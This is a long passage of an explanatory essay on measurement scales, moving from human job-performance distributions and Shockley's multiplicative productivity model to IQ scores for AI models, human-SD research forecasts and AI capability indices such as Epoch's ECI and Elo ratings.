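The expected gain is an average over many people. With a correlation of 0.31, professionals with an IQ of 115 should produce about 115% of average output, but their individual outputs would still have an SD of about 46 percentage points. If output follows a normal curve, about two-thirds of them would produce between 69% and 161% of average output.

The test is a weak guide to which of two people will do better. A worker with an IQ of 115 produces more than a worker with an IQ of 100 about 59% of the time, or 66% if the correlation is 0.51. But if we compare the average output of 100 workers at each IQ, the higher-IQ group produces more about 99% of the time. An employer who hires thousands of people can therefore benefit from the test even though it often ranks two applicants wrongly.

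The formula describes differences between people, so it doesn't predict what would happen if one person's score rose by 15 points. Practising the kinds of problem on the test could raise the score without changing the person's work. People with high scores may also have had better schooling or health, which could improve their work in ways that have little to do with what the test measures.

Ability itself could plausibly raise output by helping people learn their jobs. Schmidt and Hunter report that mental ability is the best available predictor of how much people learn in training and on the job, and someone who learns a job faster should usually do it better. This finding makes a causal link more likely, but it is still a correlation, so it can't show how much of the 15% would remain if two workers differed only in ability.

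### Star performers

A normal curve with an SD of 48% would put about 2% of workers in complex jobs below zero output, which is impossible when output is something we can count. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that the normal curve does not fit most kinds of performance and proposed a power law instead, a distribution in which most people produce little and a few produce a very large amount.

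One paper compared how well a normal curve and a power law fit the performance of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. In its largest study, which counted articles in leading journals by 490,185 researchers, the power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields. The 8,976 people who served in the US House of Representatives up to 2009 averaged 3.4 terms, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A normal curve predicts that about 12 of them would serve more than 13 terms, but 173 did.

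O'Boyle and Aguinis left out performance that only supervisors had rated, because organisations sometimes tell supervisors to fit their ratings to a bell curve. Such ratings can't show how performance is really distributed, just as normed IQs can't for ability.

But the choice of people can also create the shape of a distribution. *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) lists seven conditions that a measure should meet before anyone draws conclusions about how performance is distributed. For example, it should include the full range of performers, cover a fixed period and compare people in similar jobs. The study of researchers included only people with at least one article in a leading journal, and some of the sports samples included only the top players.

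Suppose we measure only men taller than 189 cm, which is two SDs above the mean on the height curve used earlier. About 73% of them will be within 3.5 cm of that cutoff, and the rest will form a thin tail above it. The sample will look very skewed, even though men's heights follow a normal curve.

Beck and colleagues found that normal curves fitted better when measures came closer to meeting their conditions. They concluded that large departures from normality are often an artefact of measurement. O'Boyle and Aguinis had anticipated part of this objection by comparing athletes within the same team and season. The power law still fitted better in 84 of 94 samples, but each sample had only 9 to 30 athletes.

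Part of the disagreement is about what performance means. Beck and colleagues wanted to measure behaviour, while O'Boyle and Aguinis mostly counted results, such as articles or goals. Two salespeople can behave almost identically and still sell very different amounts, so behaviour in a job could follow a normal curve even if results are highly skewed.

### Shockley's product of small advantages

In 1957 William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for inventing the transistor, suggested how modest differences between people could produce very large differences in results. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, describes his paper. Shockley collected publication and patent counts from research laboratories and university departments. Most researchers produced little and a few produced a great deal. The counts were roughly lognormal, meaning that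 their logarithms followed a normal curve.

To explain this, he broke the writing of a paper into eight hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with the revisions. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the chance of clearing the second, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to

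p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

A researcher who is 50% better than average at each of the eight hurdles publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers as average. A 10% advantage at each hurdle gives 2.1 times as many. One serious weakness can cancel most of a large advantage. Someone who is 50% better at seven hurdles but has a tenth of the average chance of clearing the eighth publishes 1.7 times as many papers as average.

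A factor of 26 is not always possible, because no chance can exceed 100%. If the average researcher clears a hurdle 80% of the time, nobody can be more than 1.25 times as likely to clear it. If that were true of all eight hurdles, the best possible researcher would publish about six times as much as the average one. The largest ratios are therefore possible only when most people usually fail the hurdles.

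Multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms, so the formula for the SD of a composite score also applies to the logarithm of output. Suppose each factor is lognormal, and a person one SD above the middle on a factor has 1.28 times the typical value. If the eight factors are independent, a person one SD above the middle in output publishes about twice as much as the typical researcher. If the factors have an average correlation of 0.5, that person publishes about 4.4 times as much, because people who are strong on one factor tend to be strong on the others.

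The next table shows the share of all output that the most productive tenth would produce under these assumptions. The last row is a power-law example from Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*.

| Distribution of output | Share produced by the top tenth |
|---|---|
| Normal, with an SD of 48% | 18% |
| Eight independent factors | 28% |
| Eight correlated factors | 59% |
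| Power law with a very heavy tail | 99.5% |

In a model like Shockley's, a lead in IQ would multiply output, as in the multiplicative world described earlier. If IQ had a correlation of 0.31 with the logarithm of output, a 15-point lead would raise typical output by about 25% if the factors behind output were independent and 59% if they were correlated. That correlation comes from ordinary jobs, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the effect of the same IQ gap can depend on the structure of the work.

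### What a skewed distribution can't tell us

A lognormal distribution of papers doesn't prove Shockley's explanation. Readers of the blog post pointed to the Matthew effect, in which early success brings funding and recognition that make later success easier. Two equally able researchers could then publish very different numbers of papers because one was lucky early on. Others noted that researchers collaborate, so a person who writes badly can work with someone who writes well.

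Joo and colleagues tried to infer the cause of a distribution from its shape. They compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples, which included call centre workers and electrical fixture assemblers as well as athletes and writers. In 75% of the samples, a distribution with an exponential tail fit best. Such a distribution is skewed, but its tail thins out faster than that of a pure power law. This result corrects the earlier claim that power laws are the rule; Aguinis co-wrote both papers.

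They interpreted the exponential tail as a sign that some people steadily add more output per period than others. In their scheme, a lognormal shape indicates that past output increases future output. But Shockley's hurdles produce a lognormal shape without any such feedback. Different processes can produce the same curve, so I doubt that the shape alone can show why some people produce so much more than others.

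### Output and pay

Money also has a true zero, but comparing two people's pay can give a very different ratio from comparing their output. Shockley observed that the best researchers might earn only 50% to 100% more than average while producing ten or more times as much. He concluded that laboratories should hire the most productive people even at much higher salaries. However, counting papers treats them all as equally valuable, so ten times as many papers may not be worth ten times as much to an employer.

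In ordinary jobs, Schmidt and Hunter put the SD of the dollar value of output at 40% of the average salary or more. For a job that pays $40,000 on average, that is at least $16,000 a year. If IQ and output correlate at 0.31, a 15-point lead in IQ predicts at least about $5,000 more output a year. How much of this the worker receives depends on the employer's pay scale, so the ratio between two people's earnings partly reflects how their employers set pay.

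The same IQ lead could also be worth more dollars at higher salaries. If each IQ point raised pay by 1%, a 15-point lead would add about $6,400 to a $40,000 salary and $12,900 to an $80,000 salary.

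## Giving AI systems IQ scores or human standard deviations

Employers can predict a worker's output from a test score because researchers have compared thousands of people's scores with their work. AI models can take the same tests, and some websites now publish IQs for them. The simplest way to calculate one is to give the model a test made for people, count its correct answers and look up the IQ of a person with that score.

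### From puzzle answers to an AI's IQ

The best-known scores come from Tracking AI, a website that uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute time limit. Each puzzle is a grid of nine boxes with one empty, and the test taker chooses the missing shape from six options. Each correct answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. Possible results range from an IQ of 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test can't replace a professional one.

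Early models often misread the pictures, so Maxim Lott of Tracking AI described each puzzle in words, as if to a blind person. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he reported that GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. To score weaker models, he extended the scale downwards at 3 points per puzzle. Random guessing gets about 5.8 puzzles right, 7.2 fewer than GPT-4, so a random guesser has an IQ of 63.5 on this scale.

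OpenAI's later model o1 solved 25 of the puzzles, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. That is 1.9 times as many as GPT-4. Each puzzle has six options, so we should expect about one lucky guess for every five wrong answers. Subtracting these guesses leaves 23 puzzles for o1 and 8.6 for GPT-4, a ratio of 2.7. Easier or harder puzzles would change both ratios.

The Mensa puzzles are public online, so a model may have seen them in training. Lott therefore wrote new puzzles and kept them offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes an unpublished test of 100 pattern-recognition questions and gives April 2025 scores for both tests.

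| Model | Public test | Unpublished test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, suggest that models do better on the public test partly because they have seen its questions. The unpublished test could also be harder, or could convert answers to IQs differently. Tracking AI had not explained how it does the conversion. Each score is an average of seven attempts, reported without a margin of error. The ratio between two models' scores also depends on the test, with o3's IQ 1.4 times GPT-4o's on the public test and 1.8 times on the unpublished one.

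ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the unpublished test and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 130. Models had already passed 140 on the public test, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026). The gap between the best models' public and unpublished scores had narrowed, but it would narrow anyway as unpublished scores rose, because public scores cannot exceed 145. The rise from 116 to 136 on unpublished puzzles is better evidence of real improvement than any public score, although models could have practised on similar puzzles.

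A second website, Ryan Shea's AI IQ, bases its scores on 12 benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers compare models, rather than on an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) explains that the site converts each result into an IQ with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" and averages the results for abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. In May 2026 this gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136.

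A human IQ ranks a person's combined score against other people's, so it can differ from a plain average of this kind. If the four areas had an average correlation of 0.5 among people, a person with 136 in each would have a composite of about 146, because so few people do that well in all four. To make the same adjustment, Shea would need a norm sample of people who had taken the benchmarks. One of them, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, and its makers rejected any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). They set its difficulty by what AI models could do, so it has no natural place on a human scale. The site calls its IQ scale a metaphor, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

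### A test taker from outside the norm sample

An IQ gives a person's position among people of the same age, and an AI model doesn't belong to any age group. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results* argues that human norms don't apply to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, any more than they apply to dogs, dolphins or dictionaries. We can still say that a model solved more puzzles than 99% of people would, but we can't assume that its other abilities are equally rare.

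People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, so a person's score on 35 visual patterns helps predict their vocabulary and arithmetic. AI models' abilities can be much more uneven. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes a psychologist giving ChatGPT a standard adult IQ test, on which it got the highest possible scores on the subtests for general knowledge and for saying what two things have in common. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports newer research in which models reasoned very well with words but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the older example of Deep Blue, a computer that beat the world chess champion but couldn't play checkers.

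Changing the format of a puzzle can change an AI system's IQ score by more than most differences between people. On the Mensa test, CryptoSlate reported a score of 122 for the text version of OpenAI's o1 Pro and 86 for the version that reads images. That 36-point difference is as large as the gap between an average person and someone in the top 1%. People take this test by looking at pictures, so 86 is the fairer score to compare with theirs, but 122 may be a better guide to how well the model reasons once it knows what the puzzle shows.

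These differences don't rule out a shared scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point to evidence that people and AI systems both fail more often as problems get harder, provided that researchers measure difficulty well. They propose 18 separate scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge. The level of a problem is

L = −log_B(p)

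where p is the share of the world's population who would solve it and B is a constant. If B is 10, one person in 100 can solve a problem at level 2 and one in 10,000 can solve a problem at level 4. Real tests cover only some groups, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do, taking account of age, schooling and other differences.

They treat these as ratio scales. Level 0 means that everyone succeeds, and changing the base B multiplies every level by the same constant, so level 4 is twice level 2 whatever the base. But this is a ratio between logarithms of how rare success is. With a base of 10, if schools improved until one person in 10 could solve a problem that one in 100 can solve now, the problem would drop from level 2 to level 1. An AI that could only just solve it would drop too, without having lost any ability.

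### Scores beyond the range of people

In spring 2026, Tracking AI listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 150 on the Mensa Norway test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The highest IQ that Mensa Norway gives is 145, and a ranking cited by VentureBeat lists the same model at 145. Jaš and Gams extended the trend in the best public scores and projected an IQ of about 170 by September 2026. The test can't produce that score, and a model that solves all 35 puzzles can't show further improvement on it.

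Another method avoids the ceiling by starting from rare human achievements. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026) estimates that about one American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On a normal curve, that rarity corresponds to a "Math IQ" of 177. The number depends on who enters and trains for the contest as well as on who could succeed. The method also has no one left to compare an AI with beyond an IQ of about 195, above which the curve predicts only one of the world's 8 billion people. An AI slightly better than every living mathematician would therefore get the same result as a vastly better one.

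The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, he wrote, because it could be a collection of specialised programs that are superb at IQ questions but useless at most other things.

An IQ of 6,455 is 424 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean on a scale with an SD of 15. We would expect to find one person with that score only in a population whose size is a number with about 39,000 digits. The score is 65 times the average, but the same position on a scale with an SD of 24 would be 103 times the average. We couldn't use either ratio to determine whether an AI with that score could run a company or cure a disease.

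### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that artificial superintelligence would be 10,000 times smarter than humans. This claim makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a ratio scale. Multiplying the average IQ by 10,000 gives an IQ of one million, which has the same problem as Bostrom's IQ of 6,455.

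The number could be meaningful as a ratio of speed or output, but only for a specified task. An ordinary laptop is already far more than 10,000 times as fast as a person at multiplying two ten-digit numbers. In Shockley's model of research, an AI would produce 10,000 times as much as a person if it were 3.2 times as good at each of the eight hurdles. This is possible only if people usually fail at each hurdle.

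Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. If we take this as a definition, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. But we still can't say how many times more intelligent one model is than another, because the ratio depends on the unit we use for resources. Suppose one model uses $1 million of resources and another uses $1 billion. The base-10 logarithms are 6 and 9, so the second model would be 1.5 times as intelligent. If we count in thousands of dollars, the logarithms are 3 and 6, and it would be twice as intelligent.

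Notes from the Circus objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. Under Altman's rule, each step takes the same proportional increase in spending, but that doesn't show that each step adds the same amount of ability. Altman also wrote that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" rises super-exponentially. If intelligence were instead measured by its economic value, that value would, by definition, rise linearly with intelligence.

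Measuring progress in IQ points per year also assumes that every point is an equal step. The chart on the AI IQ site rises from about 75 for GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 to about 135 for the best models in early 2026. VentureBeat describes this as roughly 60 points in 30 months, which is 1.6 SDs a year. We can call the first 15 of those points and the last 15 equal gains only if we trust the shape of AI IQ's hand-calibrated curves.

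### Research skill in human SDs

Some forecasters use human SDs to estimate how productive an AI would be at research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025 to predict when AI will automate AI research and how much progress will then speed up. One of its inputs is "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and learning from them. The model rates an AI's taste relative to human researchers, in SDs, and converts that rating into research productivity.

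The conversion assumes that the value researchers get from their experiments is lognormal, so each SD multiplies it by the same factor. If the best researchers are z_top SDs above the median and get R times as much from an experiment, an AI that is z SDs above the median gets

R^(z / z_top)

times as much as the median researcher. Suppose, for illustration, that the best researcher is one in 1,000, or 3.09 SDs above the median, and that R is 4. Each SD then multiplies the value of an experiment by 1.57. A forecast also needs an estimate of how fast further training moves an AI up the scale.

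The data for R are weak. Researchers can say how much more their best colleagues learn from the same computing power, but companies don't give hundreds of people the same question and budget to measure this. Estimates of R therefore depend heavily on judgement, even within the human range.

Above that range, the form of the conversion matters more than R. The AI Futures Project defines artificial superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The definition compares two differences, so it needs only an interval scale. In the research taste example, it puts superintelligence 9.27 SDs above the median. The table compares the lognormal conversion with one in which each SD adds the same amount.

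| Researcher | SDs above the median | Value if each SD multiplies | Value if each SD adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway to the best | 1.55 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.09 | 4 | 4 |
| Superintelligence | 9.27 | 64 | 10 |

The two conversions give the same values for the median and the best researcher, and careful measurements halfway between those points might distinguish them. But for superintelligence, one gives more than six times the value of the other, and no human data extend that far.

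When stated as an assumption, the conversion has advantages over a claim like Son's. It specifies a task, and the value of an experiment can have a true zero if we measure it by something like the computing power it saves. Critics can replace R or the lognormal curve and see how much the forecast changes. The calculation also starts from human researchers, so the forecaster doesn't have to invent a starting point.

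The case against rating AI systems in human standard deviations (SDs) is that a score far above the best human no longer describes a position among people. A score of 9.27 SDs is only another way of writing "64 times as productive", which a forecaster could estimate directly. An AI may also choose experiments very well in one area and badly in another, so a single score can hide the weakness that slows its research. And if research taste mainly means picking experiments that work, the gains from it are limited. If the median researcher's experiments succeed one time in five, perfect taste can produce at most five times as many successes, so each success would have to be worth about 13 times as much to reach 64 times the value.

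## Indices that combine many AI benchmarks

Researchers can also compare AI models to each other rather than to people. Any single benchmark does this badly because it separates models only within a limited range of ability. According to Epoch AI, the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 solves 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a later benchmark that imitates a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GSM8K leaves almost no room to show improvement over GPT-4, and OTIS Mock AIME is too hard to separate GPT-4 from weaker models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale that covers the whole range.

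### From benchmark results to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response model with varying slopes, applied to a model's average score on a benchmark instead of its answer to one problem. A steep slope means that the benchmark's problems are similar in difficulty, so scores climb quickly from near 0% to near 100%.

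Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced all the scores. Because most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, the researchers kept only models with results on at least four. Scores from models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark show how far apart the two are in difficulty. This makes it possible to compare an early model tested on school problems with a recent one tested on research mathematics. The calculation does not use release dates, so it doesn't build in any trend over time.

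Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. As in the Rasch model, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

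### 167 against 125.8

In September 2026, Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 167. GPT-4 has 125.8, so Astra's score is 1.33 times as high. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 100 and 200, GPT-4 would have 79 and Astra 285, which is 3.6 times as high. The index would still predict the same benchmark results.

The two published scales give different ratios for the same two models. On the scale that starts from WinoGrande, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting, which lets it reason for longer before it answers, has 2.65, or 1.66 times as much. On the ECI, they have 125.7 and 149.6, a ratio of 1.19.

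Ho and colleagues suggest that a better way to read the numbers is to compare differences with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4 (0.53 on the WinoGrande scale and 0.46 on the ECI). The small difference probably arises because the two scales come from different collections of scores. Astra is 0.7 of a jump above GPT-5, and choosing different reference models would not change that.

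These comparisons treat the ECI as an interval scale, and they can conflict with people's impressions. Many people thought GPT-5 was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. When Ho and colleagues included older models, they estimated the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Equal steps on the index may also not be equally impressive, since the fitting procedure doesn't account for how useful or surprising an improvement is.

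### What the same number of points does on different benchmarks

Epoch's table lists ECI scores next to results on two mathematics benchmarks. FrontierMath, the harder of the two, contains advanced problems that mathematicians wrote to challenge AI models.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% | no result |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
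| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% | 6% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4.1 scores 10.6 points higher than GPT-4 on the index and solves 38 times as many of the contest problems. GPT-5 scores 13.8 points higher than GPT-4.1 but solves only 2.3 times as many contest problems, because it can't score above 100%. Its FrontierMath score is about four times GPT-4.1's. GPT-5 scores 5.7 points higher than o3 on the index, 3 percentage points higher on the contest problems and 15 percentage points higher on FrontierMath.

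Using the ratio of correct to wrong answers removes the effect of the ceiling, but the increases still differ between benchmarks. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the ratio rises by a factor of 11 on the contest problems and 5 on FrontierMath. The formula allows for this difference because each benchmark has its own slope. It does not allow for the first step on the contest problems, where a smaller gain in ECI raised the ratio by a factor of about 60. Rounding accounts for some of this. If GPT-4 solved 1.4% of the problems, which the table would show as 1%, the factor would be 43.

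The remaining difference reflects how far individual models depart from the curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason have nearly the same ECI, 136.2 and 136.4, but the first solves 22% of the contest problems and the second 51%. GPT-5 has a slightly lower ECI at its high setting than at medium, though it does better at high on both benchmarks in the table, so its results on other benchmarks must have lowered the score.

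Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If one model leads in programming and another in locating pictures, their order on a single index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model's answers.

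### Did progress speed up in April 2024?

Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best available ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Moving the index's zero or changing the size of a point would not affect this figure, because it is a ratio of two differences. But the figure measures how much progress sped up only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 125 as at 145.

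To test for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out, with the break at the date that best fit the data. The break fell in April 2024. Before then, record capability rose by 0.352 units a year (roughly 8 ECI points), and afterward it rose by 0.689 units a year (roughly 16 points). The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

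Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up. It falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how many years they covered. They therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study. Some other evidence also suggests an acceleration. Adding the sparse results from before 2023 gives a factor of about 1.7 in mid-2024, and a separate measure, based on how long tasks take people, gives about 1.75 for the same year.

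Ho and colleagues' other checks concern the scale more than the acceleration. Using a different benchmark to fix the zero and unit barely changed the estimates. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the overall rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two predicted scores about equally well, but they did not report how this changed the acceleration.

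The choice of curve could matter because the same improvement in score represents a different amount of progress on each. On the S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 98% on a benchmark takes about four times as much extra capability as going from 50% to 60%. On the straight line, it takes 0.8 times as much. If models released after April 2024 made more of their gains near the top of benchmarks, switching to the straight line would reduce the measured acceleration. Scores near the bottom cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model had done well.

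A smooth change of scale can remove a gradual acceleration but not a sudden one. Suppose progress changed pace suddenly in April 2024, and we smoothly stretch the scale so that points at that level count for half as much. The speeds just before and just after the break are both halved, so their ratio is still 1.95. But if the record rose by 6 points one year, 9 the next and 13.5 the year after, we could count each year's gain as one unit, which would keep every model in order and remove the acceleration. Two straight lines would fit such a record reasonably well, so finding a break does not prove that the change was sudden. The evidence makes some speed-up in 2024 plausible, but the 90% figure depends on the ECI's particular scale unless the change was abrupt.

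### Averages of test results

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is simpler and averages a model's results on a set of tests. Its zero seems to have a clear meaning, since a model that fails every problem gets 0. A model with 60 points has earned, on average, twice the share of available marks that a model with 30 has.

That ratio holds only for one set of tests. Suppose model A scores 90% and 40% on two tests and model B scores 80% and 20%. Their averages are 65 and 50, so A has 1.3 times B's score. If we replace the first test with a harder one on which A gets 30% and B gets 10%, the averages become 35 and 15, and A has 2.3 times B's score. A leads on every test in both cases. Artificial Analysis revises its index as models improve. The move to version 4.3 in September 2026 lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by 13%, from 61 to 53, though the model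 was no less capable.

A score can change even if the problems stay the same, because it depends on how partial success is counted. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 30 benchmarks. Three of them check several parts of each task. On a set of legal tasks, agents passed every check in only 0.2% of attempts, but they passed 29% of the checks on average. Giving credit for each passed check would multiply the score by about 170. On a benchmark of office work, the same change raises the average from 15% to 34%. The order of the agents hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, though some of the comparisons included only a handful of agents.

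The ECI is less sensitive to such changes than an average is. If a new version of a benchmark is harder for every model, the fitting procedure can assign it a higher difficulty and leave the models' capability estimates roughly unchanged.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess, where they predict who will win. LMArena applies the idea to AI by showing people two models' answers to the same request and asking which is better. In the usual version of the formula, a model that is d points ahead of another has odds of

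10^(d/400)

of being preferred. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a model rated 1,500 is not 7% better than one rated 1,400. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model, with a second AI model in place of a test problem, and about 174 Elo points equal one logit.

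A gap in Elo ratings has a more definite meaning than a gap on the ECI. A 10-point gain on the ECI multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers by a different factor on each benchmark, whereas a 100-point Elo lead should always mean the same odds of being preferred. If this holds, and voters prefer model A to model B by 3 to 1 and B to model C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 9 to 1. If they don't, no set of Elo ratings can fit all three comparisons.

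But a model that voters prefer nine times as often isn't necessarily nine times as capable. When two models both answer an easy question correctly, their answers may differ only in style, and voters may not notice a mistake in an answer to a hard question. Ho and colleagues note that collecting votes also costs more than reusing benchmark results. Votes also provide no estimate of how hard the benchmarks are.

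### Which findings survive a change of index

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies Stevens's types of scale to AI. A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal. Perrier suggests that a capability score from an item response model would be on an interval scale. Training time and energy use are on ratio scales. Perrier wants researchers to state which relations between AI systems a number is meant to represent, and which changes to the number would preserve its meaning. He also warns that a single scale of capability might not exist, because one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others.

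The proposal is an outline and does not test any existing index. Calling a score interval because it comes from an item response model also assumes that the model's units are equal, which Lord questioned with his stretched scales. Perrier mentions conjoint measurement as one way to build better scales. The cancellation conditions that psychologists have checked on human answers could be checked on AI models too. Benchmark averages are too coarse for that, but Krsteski and colleagues have assembled results on individual tasks for 343 models.

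They used it to fit a Rasch model and compared the resulting order of 74 models with Epoch's. They deliberately compared only the ranks, and the rank correlation was 0.84, even though the two indices use different mixtures of benchmarks. This is decent evidence that different indices put models in a similar order, which is enough to call one model more capable than another.

Spacing can be much less stable, as Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* when estimating how fast AI has become cheaper. Companies often sell a new, better model for about the same price as the old one, so their price lists don't reflect most of the improvement. To account for it, Zhu built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and estimated how much the price of a fixed level of capability fell from January 2025 to July 2026.

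The scale relied on ten benchmarks to link older models with newer ones. Six behaved differently for models from different years, which could mean that some models had seen the problems in training. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the order of 496 models was almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline shrank from 59% a year to 32%.

The change came from the distances between models. A model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much on the original scale but only 1.6 times as much on the new one, so the improvement in the models on sale was worth less money. Zhu concludes that "agreement on rankings does not license claims about levels or increments".

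The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhu calculated the 59% and 32% figures as if every capability estimate were exact. With the method Zhu chose in advance, which allows for errors in those estimates, removing the six benchmarks reduced the estimated fall in price from 40% to 29% a year, a difference that chance could explain. All the central estimates still show a faster fall than the 7% a year in the list prices of individual models, so the direction of the finding is better supported than its size. With the six benchmarks removed, however, the results from two of Zhu's three methods were consistent with no fall at all in the price of a fixed level of capability.

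Other researchers now use ECI differences as distances. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined academic papers that test AI models and found that the median paper used models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. They describe this gap as about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 149.9. The finding that papers tested weaker models than the best available depends only on the order of the scores, so it should hold under most changes of index. The factor of 1.3 is meaningful only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale, and it also depends on the edition of the ECI. Epoch's earlier table put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 139.2 at most, which is at least 10.8 points below GPT-5, fixed at 150 by definition. The score of 142.0 puts it only 8 points below.

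## AI scales built on task time, difficulty and search effort

The size of an ECI point depends on the two models that Epoch AI chose as references. Other researchers have looked for a unit outside the test, using the time a task takes a person, the share of the world's population who could solve a problem, or the amount of searching needed to find an answer. Time and the amount of searching both have a true zero, but a ratio of either may not be a ratio of ability.

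### Measuring tasks in human hours

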